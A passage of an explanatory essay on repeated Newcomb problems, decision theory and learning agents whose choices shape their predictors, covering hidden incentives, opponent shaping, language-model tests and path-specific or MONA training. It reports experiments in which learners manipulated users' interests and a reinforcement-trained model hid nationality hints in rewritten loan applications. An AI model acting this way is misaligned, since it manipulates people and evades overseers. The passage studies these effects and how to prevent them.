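Now suppose the agent reaches the last round with no memory of its past choices. It knows that it is playing the copy predictor, and that it is equally likely to be a type that takes one box in 90% of rounds or a type that does so in 10%. Its choice in this round is its only evidence of which type it is.

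Before it chooses, the agent thinks the box is as likely full as empty, because the two types average out to a 50% chance of one-boxing in the previous round. CDT uses that probability for both options:

- one-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- two-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

For EDT, taking one box raises the probability that the agent is the 90% type from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance that it also took one box in the previous round is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If it takes both boxes, the corresponding chance is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. The values are:

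- one-boxing: 0.82 × $1,000,000 = $820,000
- two-boxing: 0.18 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $181,000

So EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both. Only the agent's memory has changed, while the predictor, the payoffs and the round are the same.

The types don't need to be so far apart. If they one-box with probabilities p and 1 − p, a full box is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by (2p − 1)², and EDT recommends one-boxing when (2p − 1)²M exceeds K. This requires p to be above about 0.516 with the standard sums, 0.66 with M/K = 10, and 0.85 with M/K = 2.

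If the program uses majority rule over a long record, the example becomes the original puzzle. The box is almost certainly full for the 90% type and empty for the 10% type. One-boxing is worth about $900,000 and two-boxing about $101,000, the same values Neal gets for a single choice with a predictor that is right 90% of the time.

Against the copy predictor, EDT can recommend one box even when the agent's final choice depends only very weakly on the disposition behind its earlier choices. The dependence may be weak because an agent that deliberates no longer chooses at random like either type. Suppose the old disposition produces the final choice only some of the time, and otherwise the agent is equally likely to settle on either option. EDT then recommends one box if the old disposition produces the choice more than about one time in 640. If the old disposition has no influence on the final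 choice, that choice is no evidence about the earlier ones, and EDT recommends both boxes.

An agent that has forgotten its past choices still knows its type if it can tell that its current probability of one-boxing is 0.9. It expects a full box with probability 0.9 whatever it does now, so both theories value taking one box at $900,000 and taking two at $901,000. Neal makes this point about participants who randomise, and it also applies to a predictor trained on past choices.

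Partial memory has a gradual effect. Suppose the predictor again uses majority rule over a long record, and the agent remembers a small sample of its choices. If one-boxing leads by four in that sample, the agent is 99.98% sure that it is the 90% type. Taking both boxes would still lower the probability of a full box by about 0.14 percentage points, which is worth roughly $1,350, so EDT recommends one box. With a lead of five, the drop in probability is worth only about $150, so EDT recommends both boxes. By symmetry, EDT also recommends both boxes when two-boxing leads by five.

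### Would the agent want its record back?

Spohn treats forgetting as a change for the worse that a sensible agent tries to prevent, for instance by writing things down. This is awkward for EDT, as the case of the forgetful agent shows.

After round 9, the programmer might offer the agent a note recording its latest choice, to read in round 10. If the agent took one box in round 9, it knows when offered the note that the next box will be full. It also foresees that without the note it will follow EDT and leave the $1,000. The note would prevent that, so it is worth up to $1,000 to the agent.

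In round 10, after the agent has forgotten everything, the same note looks harmful. If the agent reads it, EDT will recommend taking both boxes whatever it says. If deciding to read is no evidence of the agent's type, reading has an expected payoff of 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $501,000, compared with $820,000 for leaving the note unread and taking one box. A follower of EDT would therefore pay up to $319,000 to avoid reading it. A follower of CDT would be indifferent, since they will take both boxes either way.

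Critics of EDT can reasonably count this against the theory, because the box's contents are already fixed and reading a note about them cannot take the money away. A defender can answer that, among forgetful agents, those who leave the note unread and take one box collect $820,000 on average. But those agents are mostly the 90% type, who would have found a full box anyway, so the argument returns to the dispute over the single choice. Repetition explains mechanically why the predictor is accurate, but it doesn't settle which side is right.

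### When the disagreement disappears and when it is only hidden

Against the copy predictor, the theories' recommendations depend on whether this agent's choice can affect a later reward it cares about and whether the agent knows its own record.

| Does a later reward depend on the choice? | Does the agent know its record? | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One box | One box |
| No | Yes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
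| Yes | No | One box | One box |
| No | No | Both boxes | One box |

Causal and evidential decision theory agree when the agent knows the record. In the first two rows, the agent's choice is no evidence about the current box, so P(s | a) equals P(s) and the two calculations have the same terms. This would still be true if the prizes or the discount factor changed.

CDT and EDT still disagree when the agent cares about later rewards, but they can give the same advice. In the third row, with a discount factor of 0.9, one-boxing comes out $899,000 ahead under CDT, entirely because of its effect on the next box. EDT includes that sum and adds at least $640,000 for what the choice indicates about the present box. Both totals are positive, so both theories recommend one-boxing. If the agent learns that this is the last round, one-boxing comes out $1,000 behind under CDT, which then recommends two-boxing,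 while EDT still recommends one-boxing.

CDT recommends one box once the chance of another round exceeds K/M, so even a small chance can hide its disagreement with EDT. With the standard sums, both theories give the same advice to a forgetful agent that assigns another round a probability of just 0.2%. With M/K = 2, their advice to that agent differs until the probability reaches 50%.

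## Which learning algorithms respond to the effect on later predictions

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows how the predictor works. A learning algorithm usually starts without that knowledge and adjusts its policy to the rewards it receives. If the predictor is trained on the agent's past choices, one-boxing leads it to fill later boxes, regardless of which algorithm the agent uses. But an algorithm will learn to one-box only if its training signal credits the later prize to the earlier choice, or if the choice and the prize are correlated in some other way.

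Krueger and colleagues use four terms to separate these cases. An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and experience, would learn to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. A learner *pursues* a revealed incentive if it does behave that way, though bad luck or short training can prevent this.

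All the learners below have an incentive to one-box, but some do not detect it. The examples use M = 10 and K = 1.

### Q-learning with the last choice as input

Q-learning works like SARSA, the algorithm in the Munich experiment, except that it looks ahead to the highest estimate in the next state, whichever action the agent takes there. It keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state. Against the copy predictor, the programmer can use the agent's last choice as the state. The agent then always knows whether the box is full, and the environment is an ordinary Markov decision process. With γ = 0.9 and enough exploration, the estimates approach these values:

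| State | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Last choice was one box (box full) | 100 | 92 |
| Last choice was both boxes (box empty) | 90 | 82 |

Because the algorithm counts the value of the next state, its estimate for today's choice includes the effect on tomorrow's prize. One-boxing leads to a state worth 100 and two-boxing to a state worth 90, a difference that discounting reduces to 9. Two-boxing gains the 1 in the transparent box, so one-boxing is ahead by 8 in both rows. This is the net gain γM − K from the earlier calculation, and the algorithm reaches it without any knowledge of the predictor.

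A high discount factor helps only if the algorithm's input includes whatever determines the forecast. If the programmer removes the last choice from the input, the algorithm has only one estimate per action. As in the Munich experiment, the estimates then differ only through the immediate reward, so the algorithm credits the later prize no better with γ = 0.99 than with γ = 0. If the predictor has a longer memory, the input has to include different information, such as the current average under exponential averaging.

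### A myopic learner that cycles

A myopic learner with one estimate per action and a learning rate of 0.1 uses the rule

Q(a) ← Q(a) + 0.1 × [r − Q(a)]

and picks the action with the higher estimate, apart from occasional random tries. If both estimates start at zero and the first box is full, the first choice tends to stick. One-boxing pays 10 every time, so its estimate climbs. Two-boxing pays 11 once and then 1 in every round, which still keeps its estimate above zero.

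Random tries can lead a one-boxer to switch to two boxes, because each time it tries two boxes in isolation, the box is full and it gets 11. Suppose that such tries have raised its estimate for two boxes to 10, equal to its estimate for one box, and that it tries two boxes again in round 1.

| Round | Choice | Opaque box | Reward | Estimate for one box | Estimate for two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
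| 1 | Both (random try) | Full | 11 | 10 | 10.10 |
| 2 | Both | Empty | 1 | 10 | 9.19 |
| 3 | One | Empty | 0 | 9 | 9.19 |
| 4 | Both | Full | 11 | 9 | 9.37 |
| 5 | Both | Empty | 1 | 9 | 8.53 |
| 6 | One | Empty | 0 | 8.1 | 8.53 |
| 7 | Both | Full | 11 | 8.1 | 8.78 |
| 8 | Both | Empty | 1 | 8.1 | 8.00 |

From round 3, the learner repeats a cycle of taking one box once and then both boxes twice. It averages 4 a round, where a constant one-boxer would get 10. One-boxing in round 3 fills the box in round 4, but the learner takes both boxes in round 4 and credits the prize to two-boxing. It only one-boxes right after a round of two-boxing, when the box is empty, so one-boxing always pays nothing.

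The cycle eventually ends. Each one-boxing round lowers the estimate for one box by a tenth, which puts it back below the estimate for two boxes, so the learner never takes one box twice in a row except by a random try. The two-boxing stretches get longer, and after about 180 rounds without a random try, the estimate for one box drops below 1. The estimate for two boxes can't fall that low, so the learner takes both boxes from then on.

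A learner of this kind can also keep one-boxing for a reason unrelated to the effect on later boxes. Oesterheld (2018) shows in *Doing what has worked well in the past* that repeating actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems leads to EDT. The learner estimates the value of an action by averaging the rewards from rounds when it took that action. If its one-boxing rounds come in long runs, the box is full in most of them, so the average for one-boxing is high. The learner is then using its choice as evidence about the box, much like the agent that has forgotten its record.

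### A policy-gradient learner with refits between episodes

A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the action probabilities directly, in the direction that raises the expected return of an episode. Let x be the probability of one-boxing. Suppose the program fills the box with a fixed probability f throughout an episode, and refits f to the agent's record only after the episode ends. The expected reward per round within the episode is

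10f + (1 − x).

For any fixed value of f, the program's estimate of x, raising the agent's probability x of taking only one box lowers the expected reward at a rate of 1. The learner therefore lowers x, the program lowers f to match, and this repeats until the agent always takes both boxes and earns 1 a round. Once the refit has caught up, f equals x and the expected reward is 1 + 9x, which rises with x at a rate of 9. The learner's gradient omits this gain because it comes after the episode has ended.

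In performative reinforcement learning, the environment responds to the deployed policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes the performatively optimal policy, which earns the most in the environment it produces, from a performatively stable one, which repeated retraining in a temporarily fixed environment can reach. According to the paper, earlier algorithms all aimed for the stable policy even though it is suboptimal. In this example, two-boxing is stable and earns 1, while one-boxing is optimal and earns 10.

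Refitting the predictor during the episode can reverse the direction in which the learner moves. In a ten-round episode against the copy predictor, nine of the ten boxes depend on earlier choices in the same episode. If there is no discounting and each choice is credited with all later rewards in the episode, the total reward rises with x at a rate of 9 × 10 − 10 × 1 = 80, so the learner moves toward taking one box.

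### Selection among agents

A programmer can also train several agents and keep the ones that earn the most. If each agent plays 100 rounds against its own copy predictor and the box starts full, a constant one-boxer averages 10 a round and a constant two-boxer averages 1.1. Selecting on that average favors one-boxers, even if every agent's learning rule is myopic, because the average includes the effect of each agent's earlier choices on whether its later boxes were full.

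| Learner | What its training signal credits to today's choice | Usual result with M = 10 and K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with its last choice as input, γ = 0.9 | Today's reward and the discounted value of the next state | One-boxing |
| Myopic learner with one estimate per action | Today's reward | Depends on its start; it can cycle before settling on two-boxing |
| Policy gradient, with refits between episodes | Rewards in an episode during which the forecast is fixed | Two-boxing |
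| Selection on average reward over many rounds | All the rewards in the period of comparison | One-boxing, unless the agents' own learning undoes it |

### An agent that plays against its past self

Krueger and colleagues tested several of these learners in their version of the prisoner's dilemma. This game is the copy predictor with M = 1 and K = ½, with every reward lowered by 1. They wanted the agent to be myopic and therefore to defect, which corresponds to two-boxing. An agent failed the test if it cooperated more often than it defected. The agent could not see its previous move, and its policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting.

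Their baseline, a simple policy-gradient algorithm called REINFORCE with γ = 0, almost never cooperated. They then added population-based training, a form of selection. After every interval of T steps, it scores each agent by its reward on the last step, replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Populations of up to 1,000 agents trained this way often failed the test, although the reward function had not changed. Larger populations and shorter intervals led to more cooperation.

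Counting rewards over a longer period can't explain the failures at T = 1, where the selection step compares agents on a single reward. Krueger and colleagues proposed a second mechanism, in which an agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step and so tends to have a higher reward.

They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and receive 0. One switches to defecting and receives ½, so the selection step replaces a second agent with a copy of it. On the next step, the original defector's earlier defection lowers its payoff to −½, while the new defector receives ½. A step later both receive −½, less than the remaining cooperators' 0, so the selection step starts replacing them with cooperators, and defection dies out.

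Two further experiments tested the mechanisms separately. One replaced population-based training, the outer process, with a second REINFORCE algorithm that maximized the sum of the last T rewards. Agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1, which is consistent with the longer period causing the cooperation.

The other experiment used Q-learning with γ = 0, one estimate per action and no selection. The agent chose at random in a tenth of rounds. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, at rates of around 80–90% in the runs the paper plots. The behavior persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The learner averaged all its past rewards instead of favoring recent ones, so each new reward changed its estimates less as the record grew.

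In the cooperative runs, the estimates for both actions stayed around −0.07. Cooperating pays 0 after cooperation and −1 after defection, so 7% of the cooperative moves must have followed a defection. Defecting pays ½ after cooperation and −½ after defection, so 57% of the defections must have followed another defection. Switches from cooperation to defection must be about as frequent as switches back, so the overall rate of cooperation was about 86%. The learner defected in short runs, and the low payoffs in the later rounds of those runs kept the two estimates about equal.

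Krueger and colleagues' experiment shows that setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee two-boxing, but one run in three is not a general failure rate for Q-learning. They gave each agent an invented first memory of defecting after a defection and set the starting state to cooperation. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

In a supervised version of the test, the learner is the predictor. It forecasts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast is zero for both. But if its forecast for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Such a forecast raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round and removes the first number's entire variance from the next round's error. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this, whereas those trained with population-based training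 did.

### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues then built a simplified news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article the user will click, and the site puts that article at the top. This makes that type of user more interested in that type of article. It also changes how often such users return, depending on how much they liked the article.

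The network could therefore become more accurate either by learning users' tastes or by changing the tastes and the mix of users until they were easy to predict. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 networks each, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the networks accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the user base change faster. After a few hundred steps, only one type of user typically remained.

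Drift is built into the simulation and happens even without selection, so the evidence is the difference in drift with and without selection. Selection led to less drift than the baseline when the networks' accuracy was low, and to more only when it was above about 60%. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the effect. They call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality, and it gives little indication of how large the effect would be on an actual site.

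### Context swapping

Their remedy, context swapping, runs N agents in N copies of the environment and moves every agent to the next copy after each step, so agent i is in copy (i + t) mod N at step t. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box fills the box for whichever agent enters that copy next. If N is larger than the selection interval, no agent can return to a copy and collect its own prize before the next selection step.

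In the Q-learning experiment, swapping reduced the number of mostly cooperative runs from 10 of 30 to none. With population-based training, swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the baseline level, because a cooperator then improves a rival's score. The exception was small populations with short intervals, where cooperation was still as much as 20% of moves with 10 agents and T = 1. Selection may be part of the cause, because it fills the population with copies, which makes a cooperator more likely to follow another cooperator into a room.

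In the recommender simulation, swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift when combined with selection, and it hampered learning when there was no selection. The copies of the news site end up with different users, so a network adapted to one copy is poorly suited to the next. Newcomb's problem is a more favorable case for swapping because its rules are the same in every room.

### Which side adapts faster

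In the policy-gradient example, the learner that loses money adapts while the forecast stays fixed. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) considers a decision-maker who fits a model and people who adjust their behavior to it, such as spammers facing a spam filter. It studies how the outcome depends on how fast each side adapts relative to the other.

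If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing whatever gets past it. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers change their emails only once a week, their results for the week depend mostly on how the filter changes in response to the new emails. They should choose emails with that response in mind, because they are in effect moving first. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a decision-maker that updates much faster than the people it predicts drives the interaction toward the outcome in which those people move first. A decision-maker that updates much more slowly gets the outcome in which it moves first.

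The same applies to an agent facing a program that fills the box with a probability equal to its forecast. Suppose the agent keeps x at 0.6 for 200 rounds while the program refits quickly. The forecast soon reaches 0.6, and the agent earns about 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4 a round. With x at 0.4, it would earn about 4.6. An agent that compares these averages raises x until it always takes one box. But if the agent adapts fully between refits, it ends up taking both boxes every time, and the program learns to leave the box empty.

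The agent has to do more than change slowly, however. A policy-gradient learner with a tiny step size and γ = 0 still follows a slope of −1 in every round, because it compares actions under the same forecast, so it only takes longer to reach two-boxing. The theorem assumes that, once the faster side has responded, the slower side's choices do nearly as well on average as the best fixed choice. In their simulations, Zrnic and colleagues gave the slower side a method that satisfies this assumption. It tries slightly altered policies, holds each one while the faster side makes 100 or 200 updates, and uses the results to decide which way to move.

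In those simulations, which used a standard statistical classifier, both sides often did better when the people being classified led. In Newcomb's problem only the agent gains, because the program can predict a constant one-boxer and a constant two-boxer equally well, while the agent earns 10 a round by one-boxing and 1 by two-boxing.

### Differentiating through the predictor's update

An agent that knows the predictor's learning rule can calculate its influence instead of discovering it by trial. This is the idea behind opponent shaping, a group of methods for learners that face other learners. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced the best-known one, LOLA. An ordinary learner changes its own parameters θ₁ to raise its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats the other party's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner raises

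V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the other party's next learning step. That step depends on what the LOLA learner does, so the algorithm differentiates through it and includes the effect of θ₁ on Δθ₂ in the gradient.

With Newcomb's boxes, θ₁ is x and θ₂ is the forecast f. The agent's expected reward is Mf + K(1 − x), and an ordinary learner finds a slope of −K. A predictor that reduces its squared error by gradient steps changes its forecast by η(x − f), which is exponential averaging with refit weight η. Putting the new forecast into the reward gives

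M[(1 − η)f + ηx] + K(1 − x)

with a slope of ηM − K. So LOLA moves toward one-boxing when η exceeds K/M, or 0.1 with these payoffs.

That threshold is too strict for a patient agent. At η = 0.05 the slope is −0.5, so LOLA moves toward two-boxing, even though each one-boxing choice eventually adds a full prize of 10 if the game continues indefinitely. This happens because LOLA counts only the predictor's first update, and most of the benefit comes later.

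In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, looking one update ahead can be enough to avoid mutual defection. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes how pairs of LOLA learners came to play tit-for-tat, whereas ordinary learners tend to end up defecting against each other. But LOLA requires the opponent's learning rule, and its gradient estimates are noisy. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, list these limits along with LOLA's short horizon, and explain how later methods avoid them. In these methods, the shaping agent plays through many of the opponent's updates and learns from its total reward, instead of differentiating the opponent's update.

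Garcia Segura and colleagues applied this approach to small language models, using Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for both players. Two ordinary learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting against each other. The researchers then trained a shaping agent against an ordinary learner. The ordinary learner updated after every 20-round episode, while the shaping agent updated only after five episodes and received a running count of past outcomes. The shaping agent learned to steer its opponent toward outcomes it could exploit. Its training signal covers several of its opponent's updates, just as the ten-round episode above covers several refits of the copy predictor.

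### Do language models act on such effects?

The first stage of training for most language models is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a fixed collection. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) points out that the model can't affect this collection, so pretraining gives it no incentive to represent the consequences of its own outputs. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls such training consequence-blind, but adds that this is only partly true when the collection includes text that language models have written or influenced.

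A model might still act on its influence even if training doesn't reward it for that. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers AI systems whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. Such a system could, for example, have learned to search for high-scoring predictions, and could apply that search when it recognizes that its predictions have effects. *From Simulation to Enaction* found that models with later training implicitly recognize their own text and respond by making their outputs less random. Recognizing its own outputs probably helps a model act on their effects, but giving up a reward now for a larger one later requires much more.

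*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, an early post from the test's developers, proposed giving language models the same test of cooperation with a past self. The developers saw the main difficulty as telling the model its goal. A prompt could do this, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. They preferred to fine-tune the model on immediate rewards alone and see whether it still cooperated. They would have considered cooperation a serious warning sign. The post reported no results.

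In the discussion, a reader objected that a cooperating model might only be imitating far-sighted characters from its training text. One suggestion in reply was to make the test very unlike that text, perhaps by using an invented language. The Q-learning runs give another reason for care, because fine-tuning on immediate rewards can itself produce cooperation if the algorithm picks up the correlation between successive moves. The experimenter would therefore first have to check that the algorithm passes the test with a simple agent.

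More recent experiments mostly test instead whether a model acts on later effects when its instructions tell it to maximize a long-run total. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against tit-for-tat and other fixed strategies. Each round had a known 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last, depending on the condition. With their payoffs, steady cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat only if the chance of another round is at least two thirds, so an agent should cooperate with it in the 10% and 25% conditions and defect in the 75% condition. Google's Gemini models adapted well as conditions changed, while OpenAI's stayed highly cooperative even where this greatly lowered their scores. The models often discussed the time horizon in their written reasons. These were small models from 2024 and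 2025, and today's are far more capable.

A reminder can change how a model plays even when the payoffs stay the same. *SODE* (2026) told agents that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. With this reminder, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, varied its play more with the opponent's strategy, and a measure of this variation rose from 0.53 to 0.80. A model trained only to follow instructions showed little systematic change.

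Seeing more of the record doesn't necessarily help. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of small open models play one another for 200 rounds in several social dilemmas, after telling them that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. When the models could see the last forty rounds instead of the last two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point for models with pretraining only, about 8 points for models also trained on example answers, and about 11 points for models trained further on preferences or rewards. In a separate test with identical past records, the models chose differently depending on whether the prompt described a final round or possible future rounds. Their choices therefore respond to the future, but this difference doesn't show that the models weighed the later benefit correctly.

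*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) gave 16 of the strongest current models a harder test, in which they managed buying for a simulated food wholesaler over 90 days. In most of the tasks, customers who receive short deliveries order less in later weeks. The buyer can prevent this by buying emergency supplies at an immediate cost. Only three models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, and all of them earned less than a scripted expert.

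Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models in detail. In 21.4% of the 323 runs with such customers, the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused orders to fall. It both wrote this and protected all its customers within three mornings in only 3.7% of the 323 runs. Grok 4.7 recorded the link in 26 runs but acted promptly in none of them. After the second week, none of the nine models increased its protection reliably more than it did in matched runs where short deliveries did not drive customers away. But GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had little room to do so because they were already protecting nearly all their customers by then.

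One Gemini run was close to the test with two copies of the environment. The model had protected two customers and left four exposed. On day 10 it detected that the exposed customers' orders had roughly halved while the protected customers were ordering as before, and it protected the four exposed customers that morning.

The effects of the wholesaler's choices take weeks to appear and are mixed with many other changes, so models that did poorly there might still notice what the copy predictor does from one round to the next. But their results do show that a model can notice an effect without acting on it. Bansal and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it continue from saved points in other models' runs. In a business it had not seen before, it withdrew protection from customers an average of 1.0 times per run, down from 5.8 before training. Its measured ability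 to recognize that empty shelves were hiding lost sales barely changed, from 84.7% to 85.6%.

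## How to restore the single-choice structure in an experiment

A learning agent changes its behavior, so a predictor that stops learning about it gradually becomes inaccurate. If the predictor keeps learning from the agent's choices, it stays accurate, but then one-boxing today leads it to fill boxes later. To restore the original puzzle, an experimenter needs to keep the predictor accurate without letting today's choice affect later boxes.

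Slowing the predictor down doesn't restore the single-choice structure. Suppose an agent that used to take one box 90% of the time now does so 10% of the time. With exponential averaging, the forecast falls below one half after 7 rounds if the refit weight is 0.1, and after 693 rounds if it is 0.001. In an indefinite game, though, each one-boxing choice adds an average of one full box over later rounds at either weight. The effect disappears only at a refit weight of zero, where the forecast never changes.

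The choice affects the record, which affects a later forecast, then a later box, and then the counted reward, meaning whatever reward the training process adds up when it judges the choice. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a theorem that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a causal path leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Cutting any one link in the path from choice to counted reward therefore removes the incentive to fill later boxes. But the choice must remain evidence about the current box, or CDT and EDT will agree.

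### Freezing the predictor or fitting it on other agents

The simplest remedy is to fit the predictor once and then stop adding new choices to the record. The second step is needed because the forecasts can still depend on new choices even when the formula is fixed. The copy predictor's formula, for example, never changes, but it takes the agent's last choice as its input, so that choice determines the next forecast.

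A frozen forecast becomes less accurate as soon as the agent's behavior changes. If the agent takes one box 90% of the time and the experimenter fixes the forecast at one-boxing, the forecast is right in 90% of rounds at first. But the opaque box is full whatever the agent does, so an agent that learns from reward shifts to taking both boxes, and once it always does so, the forecast is always wrong.

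An agent that knows the frozen forecast should take both boxes on either theory. The theories differ only if the agent doesn't know the forecast and its present choice is still evidence of how it behaved before the freeze. The more the agent has learned since then, the weaker that evidence is.

A predictor can keep learning if its data come from other agents, because the agent's own choices then don't enter the record. Neal describes a predictor that sorts participants into categories, such as college-educated people with high blood pressure, and looks up what others in the category chose. If the agent is software, the experimenter could use data from other agents trained with the same algorithm from different random starting points.

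The accuracy then depends on how much the categories differ. If there is only one category and 70% of its members take one box, predicting one-boxing for everybody is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer. The choice then gives the agent no evidence about what is in the box. With two equally large categories, in which 70% and 30% take one box, the predictor can be right about 70% of one-boxers and 70% of two-boxers. With the standard sums, that is more than enough for EDT to recommend taking one box.

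But an agent that knows its category's habits, like the philosophy student in the game-show story, can work out what is in the box. Neal considers a version in which she has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and hasn't heard what her fellow students think. Her own choice could then be evidence of what philosophy students do. But she might decide that her background makes her untypical, in which case the oracle's 99% record with philosophy students is little evidence about her own case. Neal notes that it is harder to believe you are an exception when the predictor is right 99.99% of the time than when it is right 90% of the time.

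The experimenter also has to keep the agents' rewards separate. If each agent's choices help to train the predictor that the others face, one agent's one-boxing makes the predictor more likely to fill the others' boxes. An agent whose objective counted the whole group's reward would therefore again have a motive to one-box in order to train the predictor.

### Leaving later boxes out of the objective

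The experimenter can instead leave the predictor alone and change which rewards the training algorithm counts. With γ = 0 and one-round episodes, each choice still affects the contents of later boxes, but the algorithm ignores later rewards when it evaluates that choice. The predictor keeps refitting, so it loses no accuracy. CDT recommends taking two boxes in every round. EDT can recommend taking one if the agent can't see its own past choices, as with the forgetful agent.

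Even with γ = 0, the learning algorithm may produce an agent that acts as if later rewards mattered. A third of the Q-learning runs that Krueger and colleagues tried with this setting still ended in mostly cooperative play, and selection among agents can make later rewards influence behavior again. Setting γ to zero also removes every other kind of foresight, so an agent that had to walk to the boxes before opening them would have no reason to take the first step.

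Farquhar and colleagues propose a more selective method, path-specific objectives. The designer marks part of the environment as "delicate", meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent then learns to maximize only the effects on reward that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate these effects, the designer compares the available actions as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action.

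In Newcomb's problem, the delicate part would be the record of past choices and the forecasts based on it. With the copy predictor, M = 10, K = 1 and γ = 0.9, one-boxing is ordinarily worth 8 more than two-boxing. The new calculation counts tomorrow's prize for both choices if the default action is one-boxing, and for neither if it is two-boxing. Either way, one-boxing is worth 1 less than two-boxing. The agent can still plan for any later reward that doesn't depend on the record.

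Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate part would have developed. The designer can simulate it under a trusted policy, apply a rule for how it tends to change by itself, or hold it at its current value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. When effects extend over more than one step, experiments alone generally cannot identify the part of an effect that travels along a particular path. This is less of a problem in a simulated Newcomb game, because the programmer knows the equations and can compute that part from them.

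Such an agent still takes advantage of changes it caused by accident, as one of their examples shows. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, unless one of its random exploratory moves has already knocked the person into the river, in which case it takes the short way. Similarly, a Newcomb agent with this kind of objective would collect the prize if an accidental one-boxing choice had filled the box, but it would not take one box in order to fill the next.

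The objective removes the agent's incentive to influence the delicate part, but the agent still influences it. In Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation, users' interests still drifted under path-specific training, though more slowly, and there was no meaningful loss of accuracy. This remaining influence is a drawback for a news site, but it helps in a Newcomb experiment because the agent's continuing effect on the record keeps the predictor accurate.

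In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train the agent on the reward for the current step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. They prove that this method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, gives the agent an incentive to control its current reward and approval, but not later states or rewards.

The method blocks long-range strategies that the overseer doesn't foresee, but not ones that the overseer recommends. An overseer that understood the copy predictor would rate one-boxing 9 points higher because of its effect on tomorrow's box, and the agent would take one box. To restore the single choice, the overseer has to leave later boxes out of its rating.

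The approval must not come from observed results either. In one of the *MONA* experiments, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the rewritten text. The data was built so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hint at nationality in the rewritten text, but myopic training did not. The hints returned when the approval was based on what a frozen decision-maker did with each rewritten application, because the frozen model, though no longer learning, still responded to what the agent wrote. An approval score computed by running the copy predictor one round ahead would likewise restore the motive to take one box.

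Farquhar and colleagues caution that their method only stops training from rewarding multi-step strategies, so a model may still follow one it learned elsewhere. They also expect the method to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition.

### Testing a frozen agent once

Another approach is to finish collecting the record before the game starts:

1. The experimenter stops training the agent and fixes its policy.
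2. The agent makes several sample choices, and the experimenter clears its memory after each one.
3. The program fits the predictor to the samples and fills the box.
4. The agent, again without any memory of the samples, makes one choice that counts.

The fixed policy produces both the samples and the final choice, so it is a common cause of the forecast and the choice, like the predisposition in the diagram of the original puzzle. The final choice can't affect the forecast, which came earlier, and there is no later round for it to affect.

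The program's accuracy depends on how randomly the agents choose. Suppose half of them take one box with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, and the program predicts the majority choice among an agent's samples. Its accuracy is 82% with one sample and 89.3% with five, and more samples can't raise it above 90%. With five samples, M = 10 and K = 1, one-boxing is worth 8.93 under EDT and two-boxing 2.07. Under CDT, the box has a 50% chance of being full, so one-boxing is worth 5 and two-boxing 6. The theories conflict as long as the agent knows neither its samples nor its own probability of one-boxing.

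The agent also has to know that it isn't currently providing a sample. Suppose that it can't tell, that it cares about the final payout, and that the program fills the box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxing among n samples. The present choice is a sample with probability n/(n + 1), in which case one-boxing adds M/n to the expected payout. With probability 1/(n + 1) it is the final choice, and one-boxing costs K. The net gain from one-boxing is

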